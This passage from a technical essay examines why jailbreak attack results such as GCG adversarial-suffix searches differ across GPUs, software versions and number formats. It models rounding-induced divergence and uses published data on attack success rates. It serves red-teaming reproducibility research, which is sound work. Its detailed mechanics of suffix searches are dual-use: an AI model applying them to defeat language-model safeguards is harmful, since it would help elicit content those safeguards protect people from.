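- The toolkit version is the same.
- The GPUs have the same architecture, meaning the same generation of design.
- The GPUs have the same number of streaming multiprocessors, the units that run thread blocks.
- Only one stream is active, or the user has fixed the working memory for each stream.
- The library does not use its 64-bit emulation, or the user has given it enough working memory.

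The driver version is not among these conditions. NVIDIA explicitly states that the guarantee does not hold across toolkit versions. The user who started the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0* later found that the documentation already warned of this.

A new toolkit can also introduce a new kind of arithmetic. Since CUDA 12.9, cuBLAS has been able to emulate FP32 multiplication on some recent GPUs. It splits each FP32 number $a$ into three BF16 numbers:

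$$a = a_0 + 2^{-8}a_1 + 2^{-16}a_2.$$

An FP32 number has 24 significant bits, counting the leading 1, and a BF16 number has eight, so three BF16 numbers can hold the significant bits of one FP32 number. Emulated FP32 uses nine BF16 products to multiply two FP32 numbers. NVIDIA states that the result is at least as accurate as ordinary FP32, but it does not comply with IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, and its last digits can differ from those of ordinary FP32. The environment variable `CUBLAS_EMULATE_SINGLE_PRECISION` turns emulation on or off, and NVIDIA warns that its default settings for emulation may change. A run that a paper describes as FP32 could therefore have used ordinary FP32, TF32 or emulated FP32.

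### PyTorch and the model library

PyTorch does not guarantee fully reproducible results across releases, individual commits (saved changes to the source code) or platforms, or between a CPU and a GPU, even with the same seed. Two copies built from different commits can therefore behave differently, even if both commits fall between the same two releases.

Even using the same version of a released package may not be enough to reproduce a result. *Engineering the Neural Automatic Passenger Counter* (2022) reports that the same version of TensorFlow, another deep-learning framework, gave different random numbers and training results depending on where it came from. The study compared packages from the package managers pip and Conda with a version compiled from source code.

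PyTorch chooses between its attention implementations while the program runs, so an update could change which one an attack uses even if the attack's code stays the same. Researchers can restrict the choice to one implementation with `sdpa_kernel`. The determinism setting currently disables cuDNN attention, but a future release may change this. Version 9.18 of cuDNN added a deterministic backward pass for FP16, which PyTorch does not use yet. Once it does, the setting may leave cuDNN attention enabled, and the same attack could compute its losses with a different kernel.

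TF32 is easy to overlook because PyTorch's TF32 switch does not control every kernel. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* that the switch has no effect on kernels generated by Triton, a language for writing GPU kernels. On GPUs from the A100 generation onwards, Triton multiplies FP32 numbers in TF32 by default. An attack that uses such kernels could therefore compute partly in TF32 even if its code turns TF32 off in PyTorch.

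The model library can cause differences that look like hardware effects. For instance, the chat template of Llama-3.2 puts the current date in the system prompt. When tests by Cooper and colleagues ran past midnight, up to 37.6% of prompts got different responses on different GPUs, in comparisons that would otherwise have shown no difference. They fixed the date in all the experiments they report.

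### Compute units and tensor cores

The number of streaming multiprocessors on a GPU can affect how a library divides a sum. NVIDIA sells one version of the H100 with 114 multiprocessors and another with 132. Suppose, as an invented example, that a library gives every output tile the same number of thread blocks, using as many as it can without exceeding one block per multiprocessor. For a matrix product with 32 tiles, it would split each sum into three parts on the smaller version (96 blocks in total) and four on the larger (128 blocks). This example shows why knowing that two GPUs are both H100s is not enough to establish that they meet cuBLAS's conditions for reproducibility.

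In the forum post *cublasSdot_v2() gives different results when running on different GPU types*, Icey describes running the same program with the same FP32 inputs on two types of GPU. The dot products differed by $2^{-16}$ (about 0.000015) or $2^{-15}$ (about 0.000031). If the results were between 128 and 256, they differed by one or two FP32 steps.

Tensor cores, the parts of the GPU that do most of the multiplication in a language model, are another source of variation. They multiply small matrices in a single instruction. Cooper and colleagues explain that tensor cores cut off digits when they line up numbers for addition, and that the details vary between GPU generations. NVIDIA does not document these details.

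For example, suppose one tensor core keeps three decimal places and another keeps four, and each adds 0.0006 to 1 four times. The first truncates each 0.0006 to zero and returns 1.000, while the second returns 1.0024. A kernel that uses tensor cores can therefore give different results on two GPU generations even if it adds numbers in a fixed order.

Cooper and colleagues measured how often FP32 results differ bitwise between an A100, an L40S and an H100 running identical software, including PyTorch 2.6.0 and CUDA 12.4. They multiplied seven pairs of matrices of various shapes with cuBLAS, using the LayerCast method of Yuan and colleagues. The results differed between the A100 and L40S for all seven pairs, between the H100 and L40S for five, and between the A100 and H100 for four.

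When two GPUs disagreed, between 88% and 99% of the output numbers differed. The largest differences ranged from 0.00000027 to 0.0000049 times the scale of the output. Rounding a number just above 1 to BF16 can change it by up to 0.0039, roughly 800 to 14,000 times as much. The differences between GPUs therefore matter mainly when an attack runs in FP32, or when a sum is so close to a halfway point that it rounds differently to BF16.

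Some software prevents these differences by keeping the kernel fixed. ReproFuse, by Cooper and colleagues, keeps the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 inside the kernel. Instead of tensor cores, it uses ordinary multiply-and-add instructions, which give the same bits on every GPU that follows IEEE 754. The order of addition depends only on the shape of the matrices. All seven test cases gave identical bits on the three GPUs, and ReproFuse generated text 1.17 to 3.1 times as fast as LayerCast.

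ReproFuse also turns off autotuning, which times several versions of a kernel and keeps the fastest. When Cooper and colleagues ran the same search on the three GPUs, it chose the same version on all of them for only three of nine matrix shapes. Repeating the search on one GPU changed the choice for one of the nine shapes.

ReproFuse replaces only the linear layers, so an attack would still use other kernels for attention and normalisation. Its developers evaluated it on text generation, which needs no gradients. Their batch-invariance result covers at most 64 rows, fewer than the 100 rows in a single 100-token GCG candidate.

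*Verde* (2025) describes RepOps, a library that makes different types of hardware give the same results by fixing the order of operations in common layers and replacing functions such as exponentials. Without such a library, moving an attack from an NVIDIA GPU to an AMD one means using a different compiler and different mathematical functions.

Zahid, Laguna and Le (2024), in *Testing GPU Numerics*, ran more than 600,000 tests made from short random programs on NVIDIA V100 and AMD MI250 GPUs. They found small differences, some of them from the mathematical functions. Two of their examples involve remainder and rounding-up functions, which language models hardly use, so the study gives little idea of how much an attack's losses would change.

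### Seeded random numbers on different GPUs

The same seed can produce different random numbers on different GPU models. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used PyTorch to generate random integers from one seed on five types of GPU. The results were identical when they requested up to 40,960 numbers. When they requested 40,961, one GPU differed from the other four, and at 69,633 an RTX 2080 Ti also differed.

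These limits match the number of threads each GPU can run at once. The RTX 2080 Ti has 68 multiprocessors that can each run 1,024 threads, and 68 × 1,024 = 69,632. The GPU that differed at 40,961, listed in the paper as a "T40", is probably NVIDIA's T4, which has 40 multiprocessors, and 40 × 1,024 = 40,960. Each thread can produce one number up to the limit, but beyond it some threads must produce several, so the arrangement of the numbers depends on the GPU.

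Ordinary GCG stays below these limits. PandaGuard's code draws 10,240 numbers at once to choose positions for 512 candidates. With 20 positions, a search width above 2,048 would require more than 40,960 numbers. Two GPUs could then test different candidates from the first step, even if their losses and gradients were identical. This assumes that the function PandaGuard uses has the same limit as the one in the study.

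Srivastava and colleagues avoided the problem by drawing at most 40,960 numbers at a time and joining the results. Another solution is to draw the numbers on the CPU and copy them to the GPU, as Cooper and colleagues did for their test matrices.

### Models split over several GPUs

A model that is too large for one GPU can run on several. One way to divide it is tensor parallelism, which splits each weight matrix. In some layers, every GPU then holds only part of the terms of each sum, and the GPUs must add their partial results:

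$$y = \sum_{g=1}^{G} x_g W_g$$

Here $G$ is the number of GPUs, $W_g$ is the part of the matrix on GPU $g$, and $x_g$ is the matching part of the input. Going from two GPUs to four splits the sum into four partial sums instead of two. With three or more GPUs, the result can also depend on the order in which the communication software combines the parts.

The rounding can also change. If two GPUs compute partial sums of 1.0038 and 0.5019 and round them to BF16 before adding, they get 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. A single GPU that adds them in FP32 gets 1.5057, which rounds to 1.5078125 in BF16.

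*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found signs that generated text varies more when inference uses more GPUs, but it did not test searches for adversarial suffixes.

Another way to divide a model is to put whole layers on different GPUs, as Hugging Face's automatic placement usually does. Each sum then stays on one GPU, so on identical GPUs this should not change the order of addition. If a paper reports only "two A100s", readers cannot tell which method it used. The README for the original GCG code, as copied in Ecosyste.ms' *Universal and Transferable Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, reports "one or multiple" A100 GPUs with 80 GB each, so even the number of GPUs is uncertain for any particular run.

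### Verifiable training

Some of the most careful comparisons between GPUs come from work on checking other people's computations. Srivastava and colleagues wanted an auditor to be able to repeat a model's training and confirm that the company that trained it had followed the client's instructions. This requires the auditor to get identical weights, even on a different GPU.

One experiment trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, and another fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on Shakespeare. Both used A40, Titan Xp and RTX 2080 Ti GPUs with PyTorch 1.13.1 and CUDA 11.7. With fixed seeds and deterministic algorithms, repeated runs on one type of GPU gave identical models, but runs on different types did not.

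The differences between GPU types were much smaller than the effect of changing the order of the training data:

| Distance between two trained models | Different GPU type | Different data order |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.1 | 133.2 |
| Outputs | 0.26 | 5.3 |

These are averages over ten pairs of models. Changing the GPU type altered the weights only about 1/120 as much as changing the data order did, but it altered the outputs about 1/20 as much. Small changes in a model's weights therefore do not guarantee equally small changes in its outputs.

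To remove differences between GPUs, Srivastava and colleagues computed each layer in 64-bit precision and rounded its output to 32 bits. This usually gives the same result on two GPUs, but a value nearly halfway between two 32-bit numbers may round up on one and down on the other. The trainer's program therefore records which way it rounded such values, and the auditor's program copies those decisions where necessary.

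At this precision, the auditor had to correct an average of about 25 values per training step for ResNet-50 and 21 for GPT-2. With these corrections, the final models were identical for every pair of GPUs. For GPT-2, each step took the trainer 11 seconds and the auditor 13.5, compared with 8 for ordinary training. The compressed record took up about 20 MB per step.

A record of this kind for every candidate in a GCG run would be very large, but the first laboratory could save just the suffix chosen at each step. The second laboratory could then start each step from the first laboratory's suffix, draw the same candidates, and check whether its own GPU selects the same one. A different selection at one step would not affect the next, so after 250 steps the laboratories would know how often their GPUs select different candidates.

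### Checks that allow small differences

Other systems tolerate small differences in results. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to check whether a company runs the open model it claims to offer. During generation, the company's software records the 128 largest values in the model's last hidden layer, once for the prompt and then after every 32 new tokens. A checker recomputes these values on its own GPU and compares their BF16 exponents and fractions with those of the recorded values.

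The check fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ. It also fails if, among the values whose exponents match, the fractions differ by a mean of more than 10 BF16 steps or a median of more than 8. Ong and colleagues tested 400 prompts on each of three models and generated 512 tokens per prompt. The table shows the worst result for each combination of GPUs. Where it lists two GPUs, they split the model using tensor parallelism.

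| Generated on | Checked on | Different exponents, out of 128 | Mean fraction difference, in BF16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | A100 | 16 | 5.06 |
| A100 | RTX 4090 | 18 | 4.68 |
| A100 | two RTX 4090s | 19 | 4.96 |
| RTX 4090 | A100 | 16 | 6.30 |
| RTX 4090 | RTX 4090 | 20 | 4.03 |
| RTX 4090 | two RTX 4090s | 20 | 4.03 |
| two RTX 4090s | A100 | 15 | 5.15 |
| two RTX 4090s | RTX 4090 | 15 | 5.16 |
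| two RTX 4090s | two RTX 4090s | 15 | 5.15 |

Values recomputed on a different GPU differed from the originals only slightly more than values recomputed on the same one. Values recomputed on an A100 did not exactly match those it first produced, probably because the model generates tokens one at a time while the checker processes them all together. This changes the shapes of the matrices, as does changing the chunk size in an attack.

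Five BF16 steps are 2% to 4% of a value, which is a large difference. But this difference comes from the worst cases, and small errors can accumulate while a model generates text, whereas an attack computes each candidate's loss in one pass.

The method also uses only large values, which rounding affects less. In a separate test at the 2,048th generated token, the exponents matched for 99.5% of the 128 largest values but for only 91.5% of all 4,096.

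When Ong and colleagues switched between three attention implementations in Hugging Face's Transformers, they found 8 to 25 differences in which values were among the largest 128, and 16 to 28 different exponents. They also name the CUDA version as a possible cause of differences, but they compared GPUs, numbers of GPUs and attention implementations, not CUDA versions.

Real changes to the computation were easy to tell apart from these effects. Adding a short hidden instruction to the prompt changed at least 67 of the 128 exponents, and using another model changed at least 125.

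A laboratory can use such a tolerance to check a suffix from another group. If the published loss is 0.840 and the laboratory gets 0.843, rounding could explain the difference. If it gets 1.300, it should first look for a different template, number format or set of weights. GCG cannot use the tolerance to choose between suffixes, because it must select one even when several losses are almost equal.

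### Pinning versions

Pinning means fixing the exact version of each piece of software. A container makes this easier because it packages a program with its libraries, and each exact build is identified by a digest, a code calculated from its contents. Using the digest also avoids confusion between packages that have the same version number but come from different sources.

A container does not normally include the driver, which belongs to the host computer. *EigenAI* (Alves, Stephens et al., 2026) describes a service that must reproduce a model's output bit for bit when someone disputes it. Each request specifies the container digest, GPU architecture, driver and toolkit version, decoding method and seed. The service also fixes the GPU's clock speed. Fixing the driver version is a sensible precaution, but it does not show that the driver affects the numerical results, because the service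 fixes the other settings too.

The README for the original GCG code asks for version 0.2.23 of FastChat, a package that supplies chat templates, but does not give a driver, CUDA or PyTorch version. A more useful record for an attack would contain:

- the container digest, or the version and source of every package;
- the driver version;
- the full name of the GPU, its number of multiprocessors and its memory;
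- the number of GPUs and how the model was divided between them;
- the attention implementation, and the settings for TF32 and FP32 emulation;
- the finished prompt as token IDs, including any date from the template.

Pinning becomes less effective as hardware changes. A container from 2026 may have no machine code for a GPU released in 2029. If its libraries include PTX, the driver can compile it for the new GPU and the attack may still run, but with machine code that did not exist at the time of the original experiment. The driver version could then affect the replication, even if it had no effect on the original run.

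## How a rounding difference changes the attack

A different GPU, library version or chunk size may change only the last digits of a candidate's loss, and most such changes have no lasting effect on GCG. If two runs still choose the same candidate, they begin the next step with the same tokens, so the difference doesn't carry over. But if a rounding difference changes which candidate has the lowest loss, the runs continue from different suffixes and may never reach the same one again.

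### When the winner changes

Write $\mathcal{L}_b$ for the loss that candidate $b$ would have in exact arithmetic and $\hat{\mathcal{L}}_b$ for the loss the GPU computes. Suppose no error is larger than $d$:

$$\hat{\mathcal{L}}_b = \mathcal{L}_b + \varepsilon_b, \qquad |\varepsilon_b| \le d.$$

If $a$ is the best candidate in exact arithmetic, a rival $b$ can win only if its computed loss is no higher than that of $a$, which requires

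$$\mathcal{L}_b - \mathcal{L}_a \;\le\; \varepsilon_a - \varepsilon_b \;\le\; 2d.$$

Two candidates can therefore switch order only if their exact losses differ by at most $2d$, so they must be nearly tied. Suppose the exact losses are 0.9120 and 0.9135, a gap of 0.0015. The order cannot change if $d$ is 0.0005, but it can if $d$ is 0.001, because the GPU might then compute 0.9130 for the better candidate and 0.9125 for the other.

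A gap below $2d$ allows a flip but does not guarantee one, because the errors must also raise the lower loss relative to the higher one by more than the gap. All candidates in a step are made by swapping one token in the same suffix, so any two differ in at most two tokens, and their errors may be partly the same. An error shared by all candidates, such as one that raises every loss by 0.001, does not change which candidate is chosen.

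Two laboratories can apply the same reasoning to each other's results, even though the exact losses are unknown. They compute the losses of one saved set of candidates on both machines and record $D$, the largest difference between the machines' losses for the same candidate. If the candidate with the lowest loss on one machine is ahead of every other candidate there by more than $2D$, it also has the lowest loss on the other machine.

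With 512 random draws from 5,120 possible substitutions, the winning substitution will appear more than once in about 5% of steps. This check will then show a gap of zero between the two lowest losses, but the tie is harmless because both losses belong to the same suffix. The record should therefore contain the two lowest losses from different suffixes.

Choosing the candidate with the lowest computed loss also favours candidates whose rounding errors are negative. A second laboratory that recomputes the chosen candidate's loss on another GPU should therefore expect a slightly higher value on average, even if neither laboratory has made a mistake.

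### How large the errors are

*Beyond Reproducibility* (Fu, Martínez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much token probabilities vary when a model processes the same prompt in different batches. It tested four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters: Gemma3-12B, Llama3.2-11B, Qwen3-VL-8B and a DeepSeek reasoning model based on Qwen3-8B. The models ran on an NVIDIA A100, RTX A6000 or H200, or on Huawei's Ascend 910, and all results are in BF16.

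Fu and colleagues took ten test prompts from MMLU, an exam-style test that covers 57 subjects, and filled batches of 2, 4, 8 or 16 with other MMLU questions chosen at random. They ran each configuration 50 times and compared the ten most likely tokens at each position, stopping where the responses first diverged. The preceding text was therefore the same in every comparison, as it is in an attack, where the target tokens never change.

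About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01% over the 50 runs, and about 1% varied by as much as 5%. The low variation is limited evidence of stability, because about 90% of the probabilities were below 0.1, and variation was negligible near 0 or 1 but much larger between about 0.2 and 0.8. Variation was similar across all four models, all four types of hardware, and versions of Gemma3 from 270 million to 12 billion parameters. It grew with batch size, whereas Yuan and colleagues had found slightly less variation at a batch size of 32 than at 8.

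The logits varied by similar amounts at every probability, so the softmax function must cause the pattern. If rounding shifts a target token's logit by $\delta$ relative to the others, its probability $p_{\text{tok}}$ and its loss change by about

$$\Delta p_{\text{tok}} \approx p_{\text{tok}}(1-p_{\text{tok}})\,\delta, \qquad \Delta\mathcal{L} \approx -(1-p_{\text{tok}})\,\delta.$$

The factor $p_{\text{tok}}(1-p_{\text{tok}})$ is small at both ends of the scale, but $1-p_{\text{tok}}$ is small only near 1. For a shift of 0.1, the sizes of the changes are:

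| Probability of the target token | Change in probability | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.099 |
| 0.50 | 0.025 | 0.050 |
| 0.99 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

An attack usually begins with target tokens to which the model assigns low probability. Rounding hardly changes these probabilities, but it changes the loss more than at any later point in the search. As the attack succeeds and the probabilities approach 1, the error in the loss shrinks. Near-ties between candidates may not become rarer, however, because the gaps between their losses may shrink too.

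If a token's probability is about 0.5 and varies by 5 percentage points, its loss varies by about 0.1. If the target has 20 tokens and the others do not change, the average loss varies by about 0.005. This is only a rough guide to $d$ in an attack, because the batches contained unrelated questions, whereas the candidates in a chunk have equal lengths and nearly identical text. Fu and colleagues also compared repeated runs within each type of hardware, not across types.

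### From one step to a whole run

Let $p$ be the chance that a rounding difference changes the chosen candidate in a given step. If the steps are independent, the chance that two runs still share a trajectory after $T$ steps is

$$(1-p)^T.$$

The values of $p$ in this table are illustrative, not measured:

| $p$ per step | Unchanged after 250 steps | Unchanged after 500 steps | Steps until half the runs have diverged |
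|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.7% | 69 |
| 0.1% | 78% | 61% | 693 |
| 0.01% | 98% | 95% | 6,931 |

Such a value could arise if, for example, $2d$ were 0.001 and the gap between the two best candidates were uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.1. The gap would then be small enough for a flip in 1% of steps, and $p$ would be somewhat lower because not every near-tie flips.

A whole benchmark is much harder to repeat exactly than a single attack. With 100 prompts and 250 steps each, there are 25,000 choices. Even if the chance $p$ that any one choice changes is only 0.01%, the chance that they all stay the same is about 8%.

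The independence assumption is questionable, partly because some prompts probably produce more near-ties than others. Suppose $p$ is 0.1% for half the prompts and 1.9% for the rest, so that it averages 1%. About 78% of the runs in the first group and 1% of those in the second would keep their trajectory, or 39% overall. The formula with $p$ = 1% gives only 8%.

If two GPUs are each deterministic and disagree at step 31 of an attack, they will disagree there every time the attack is repeated. In that case, $p$ is how often flips occur across many steps and prompts, not the chance of a flip when one attack is repeated.

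Two runs that have diverged can also return to the same suffix. For example, if one run changes position 3 and the other changes position 7, their suffixes match again once each run makes the other's swap, provided neither has changed anything else. This can happen soon after a flip, because any particular shortlisted substitution has about a 10% chance of being among the 512 draws in a step. It becomes less likely as more tokens differ.

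Laboratories can estimate $p$ from the trajectories that nanoGCG and *AdversariaLLM* record. For example, if 60 of 100 prompts diverge, at step 100 on average, and the other 40 match for all 250 steps, the runs made 60 × 100 + 40 × 250 = 16,000 choices up to and including any first disagreement. Of those choices, 60 differed, so $p$ is about 0.4%. If most divergences occur in the first few steps or cluster late in the search, a single value of $p$ describes them poorly.

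### Rank swaps in the shortlists

A rounding difference in the gradient can change the attack before it computes any candidate's loss. The attack ranks tokens by gradient and draws ranks at random, so if the rounding difference swaps the tokens at ranks 40 and 41, a draw of rank 40 produces a different candidate.

A swapped pair occupies two of the 5,120 shortlist entries, so the chance that at least one of 512 draws lands on the pair is

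$$1-\left(1-\frac{2}{5120}\right)^{512} \approx 18\%.$$

In most of these steps, the winner stays the same. Suppose a draw lands on one of the two ranks, so that one run tests token $u$, the other tests token $v$, and all the other candidates match. The winners differ only if $u$ or $v$ beats all the others, which has about a 0.4% chance if every candidate is equally likely to be the best. When the draws include both ranks, the two runs test the same tokens in a different order, which matters only if the order affects rounding or a tie.

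A swapped pair changes a step's winner about 0.07% of the time. If every step contained one swapped pair, about 16% of 250-step runs would diverge for this reason. With ten separate pairs per step, about 83% would. These figures are rough because tokens high on the list may win more often than those lower down.

Rounding can change more than two ranks at once. In BF16, several tokens often have exactly the same gradient value, so changing one value by a single step can move a token past a whole group. If a token rises from rank 45 to rank 40, the five tokens it passes each drop by one rank. This changes six entries, and at least one draw lands on one of them in about 45% of steps. At the end of the list, a swap between ranks 256 and 257 changes only one entry, but it lets the attack test a token that was previously unavailable.

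Sorting each shortlist by token ID before drawing would make the original order within the list irrelevant. It would not change the attack's chances of success, since all 256 tokens at a position are equally likely to be drawn. But when one token replaces another at the end of the unsorted list, sorting by ID could shift every token between their places in the sorted list, about 85 tokens on average if those places are random. Whether sorting improves reproducibility therefore depends on whether reordering or replacement is more common.

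### Continuous attacks

In an embedding-space attack, a rounding error does not disappear at the end of a step. The attack adds it to the embeddings, and the next gradient depends on them. Write $e_t$ for the distance between two runs at step $t$ along one direction, $\eta$ for the step size, $h$ for the curvature of the loss in that direction, and $r_t$ for the new rounding difference in the gradient. For plain gradient descent and a small distance,

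$$e_{t+1} \approx (1-\eta h)\,e_t - \eta\, r_t.$$

If $\eta h$ is 0.05, the distance shrinks by 5% per step. If each step also adds an error of at most 0.000001, the distance never exceeds 0.00002. But where the loss curves downwards, $h$ is negative and the distance grows. With $\eta h$ at −0.05, an initial difference of 0.000001 becomes about 0.2 after 250 steps, if the curvature stays the same. A language model's loss probably curves downwards in some of its many directions, so small errors may grow even if they shrink in most directions.

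Other parts of an attack can limit or increase the difference between two runs. In the relaxed method of Geisler and colleagues, the projection that makes the weights at each position sum to 1 cannot increase the distance between two runs, but the projection that pushes the weights towards fewer tokens can.

Some attacks use only the sign of each gradient entry:

$$x_{t+1} = x_t - \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_t).$$

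If one GPU computes a gradient entry as 0.0000001 and another computes it as −0.0000001, the corresponding embedding component moves in opposite directions in the two runs. With a step size $\alpha$ of 0.001, the two values end up 0.002 apart, which is 10,000 times the difference between the gradient entries. For 20 tokens with 4,096 components each, every step uses 81,920 signs. If rounding changed 0.1% of them, about 82 components would move in opposite directions in the two runs.

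The immediate effect on the loss is tiny, because the loss hardly depends on a component whose gradient entry is near zero. The larger risk is that the two runs, now at different points, will compute different gradients at the next step.

The clearest experiment on how such differences grow involves training a model. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, trained a ResNet-14 image classifier on CIFAR-10 with every source of randomness fixed. They then changed the starting value of one randomly chosen weight in the first layer by the smallest amount that FP32 allows, for example from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313, and trained the model again.

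The accuracies of the two models differed by 0.18 percentage points after one pass through the training data, 2.33 points after two, and 10.42 after three. At the end of training, they were almost equal again, at 90.0% and 90.12%.

Summers and Dinneen then trained 100 models for each source of variation:

| What varied between runs | Standard deviation of accuracy, in points | Test images on which two models disagreed |
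|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights | 0.23 | 10.7% |
| Nondeterministic cuDNN kernels | 0.22 | 10.5% |
| Smallest possible change to one weight | 0.21 | 10.6% |
| All sources together | 0.26 | 10.7% |

Changing the last bit of one weight had almost the same effect as using an entirely new set of starting weights. A small language model gave a similar result. Linear models, by contrast, stayed very close together throughout training, and none of their test predictions changed. Adding a single hidden layer was enough to cause the instability.

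This experiment changed a model's weights, whereas an attack changes its input, and the step sizes are not comparable. The step counts are closer, since the difference of 10.42 points appeared after about 294 of the roughly 49,000 training updates, and a typical attack takes 250 steps. In GCG, a rounding error this small would usually disappear at the next choice of suffix.

### A diverged run as a new seed

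The results of Summers and Dinneen suggest that when two runs of an attack diverge, the second amounts to another attempt with a new seed. Once the runs have different suffixes, the same random numbers no longer produce the same candidates. Individual prompts may get different verdicts, but the expected ASR is the same. On this view, a researcher who reports results over several seeds has already measured any variation that GPU nondeterminism adds.

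The argument would explain how small numerical errors can change most trajectories but barely affect a benchmark score. That would fit the view that GPU randomness is "usually negligible", which also appears in *JailbreakBench* (2024), a benchmark for attacks and defences.

The argument depends on these premises:

- Both runs minimise the same function and draw their candidates in the same way.
- Which of two near-tied candidates wins is unrelated to how well the search goes afterwards.
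- The researcher runs the attack once per prompt and keeps the result, whatever it is.
- The quantity of interest is the average over seeds, not the outcome of one particular run.

The second premise is plausible because near-tied candidates have almost the same loss. It could still fail for a single prompt, since two suffixes with equal losses may lead to very different results later in the attack. The argument requires that neither laboratory's GPU systematically picks the better suffix.

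Some evidence also suggests that different causes of divergence have similar effects. Conde and colleagues compared outputs from one autoregressive image model using LPIPS, a measure of visual difference that is 0 for identical images. Changing the GPU gave values from 0.355 to 0.383, and changing the batch on one GPU gave 0.347 to 0.381. Like the training results, these results support the argument only by analogy.

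A diverged run is not always as different as a run with a new seed. If the trajectories separate at step 240 of 250, the final suffixes probably have many tokens in common, and the verdicts are more likely to agree. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of ASR between seeds and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two runs' success rates, the standard deviation of the difference between them is

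$$\sigma\sqrt{2(1-\rho)}.$$

Two runs with different seeds have a correlation of about zero. Two runs that share a seed and diverge late are more correlated, so their success rates should differ less.

### Where the argument fails

Attacks run in different number formats minimise different functions, and running more seeds would not remove that difference. The six-point gap that Beyer and colleagues found between BF16 and INT8 could come from the format, from trajectories diverging as they would under different seeds, or from both.

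A smaller search width violates the same assumption and weakens the attack on every GPU. Reducing the width from 512 candidates to 256 discards the best of the 512 in half of the steps on average, and averaging over seeds cannot correct this loss.

Tie-breaking is harmless if the rule is unrelated to the candidates' properties. Always taking the first of several equal losses introduces no bias in ordinary GCG, because the candidates are in random order. If an implementation listed them by suffix position, the same rule would favour changes near the start of the suffix. The shortlists are more prone to bias. If several tokens tied for the last place on a list and the software always kept the one with the lowest ID, it would favour common tokens, because many tokenisers give low IDs to common pieces of text. A GPU whose software broke ties differently would search a slightly different set,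 and the difference would be biased in the same direction at every step.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* points out that repeated sampling can raise any attack's ASR if one successful attempt is enough to count the prompt as a success. Suppose an attack succeeds on a prompt in half of all runs. A researcher who suspects a hardware problem, reruns only the failures once and keeps any success will report an ASR of 75% on prompts like this one, assuming the attempts are independent. The increase comes from counting success within two attempts instead of one, not from any effect of the GPU on the attack's average result.

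The argument also doesn't apply when someone needs a specific result, such as the suffix behind a published example, because a different suffix drawn from the same distribution would not reproduce that result.

### Measured variation between seeds

If a diverged run behaves like a new seed, the variation between seeds shows how much success rates might differ between GPUs. *MixAT* (2025), which proposes a way to train models to resist attacks, measured this variation on a small scale. It ran GCG with three seeds on three versions of Zephyr-7B, an open language model, using 40 prompts from HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests. One version had no special protection, one had gone through continuous adversarial training (CAT), which uses embedding-space attacks during training, and one had been trained with the paper's own method.

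| Version of Zephyr-7B | ASR, run 1 | ASR, run 2 | ASR, run 3 | Mean | Standard deviation, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No special protection | 85.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% | 90.8% | 5.2 |
| CAT | 5.0% | 7.5% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 1.4 |
| The paper's method | 12.5% | 17.5% | 15.0% | 15.0% | 2.5 |

Each prompt accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so the largest difference in the table, from 85% to 95%, is four prompts. Three runs give only a crude estimate of a standard deviation. The runs repeated the evaluation as well as the search, so some of the variation may come from the responses or the judge.

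*MixAT* reports that success rates vary more when a model is moderately robust than when nearly all attacks succeed or nearly all fail. Its GCG results do not show this clearly, because none of the three models had a moderate success rate. The clearest example is PAIR, an attack in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. Its success rates against the CAT model were 42.5%, 17.5% and 5.0% in three runs, a standard deviation of 19.1 points. If chance acted separately on each of the 40 prompts, the standard deviation could be at most about 7.9 points, so something that affected many prompts at once probably changed between runs.

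On the unprotected model, GCG's success rate varied more with the seed than with quantisation. It succeeded on 90% of prompts without quantisation and on 85% in the first of the table's three runs, all of which used 4-bit weights. The other two runs scored higher than 90%. For a separately trained CAT model, quantisation went with a larger drop, from 25% to 12.5%, or five prompts. For a model trained with the paper's method, both results were 5%.

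If the standard deviation between seeds is 5.2 points, success rates on 40 prompts would typically differ by about 7.4 points between two seeds. If the new-seed argument holds, two GPUs using the same seed should produce success rates that differ by no more than that. *MixAT* changed the seed each time, so its figures cannot be used to test this prediction.

A direct test would run the same attack with ten seeds on each of two GPU models. It would then compare how often verdicts disagree between runs that differ only in GPU and between runs that differ only in seed. If the argument is right, the average ASR will be the same on both GPUs, and changing the GPU will reverse no more verdicts than changing the seed. *MixAT* estimates that attacking 240 prompts with GCG would take six days on one A100, or 36 minutes per prompt. At that speed, the test would take about 1,200 GPU-hours for 100 prompts,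 or 50 days on a single GPU.

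## Generating and judging the responses

A prompt can succeed on one machine and fail on another even when a laboratory skips the search and reuses a suffix that another group saved. The model still has to generate a response for a judge to evaluate, and rounding can change both the response and the verdict.

### From a small logit difference to a different response

Researchers often generate responses by greedy decoding, which always takes the token with the highest logit. *JailbreakBench* uses it for every model and stops after 150 tokens by default. If rounding shifts each logit by at most $d$, the choice of token can change only when the two highest logits satisfy

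$$z_{(1)} - z_{(2)} \le 2d.$$

This is the same condition as for two candidates in a search, but here the model selects up to 150 tokens in a row and cannot revise any of them. Suppose token A would begin a compliant sentence and token B a refusal, and their logits before rounding to BF16 are 18.06 and 18.07. BF16 numbers of this size are 0.125 apart, so A rounds to 18 and B to 18.125, and the model outputs B. If small differences in earlier layers make A's logit 18.063 on another GPU, it also rounds to 18.125. The two tokens are then tied, and the software may select A because it has the lower ID, in which case the two machines continue different texts.

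A successful GCG suffix partly protects the beginning of the response from rounding differences. If a target token has a loss of 0.05, its probability is about 95%, so every other token has at most 5%. Its logit is then at least 2.9 higher than any other token's, a gap far too large for ordinary rounding to reverse. But a 20-token target can have an average loss of 0.05 even if one of its tokens has a probability of only 50%, and another token could then be almost tied with it. The loss also covers only the beginning of the response, while the judge's verdict usually depends on the text that follows.

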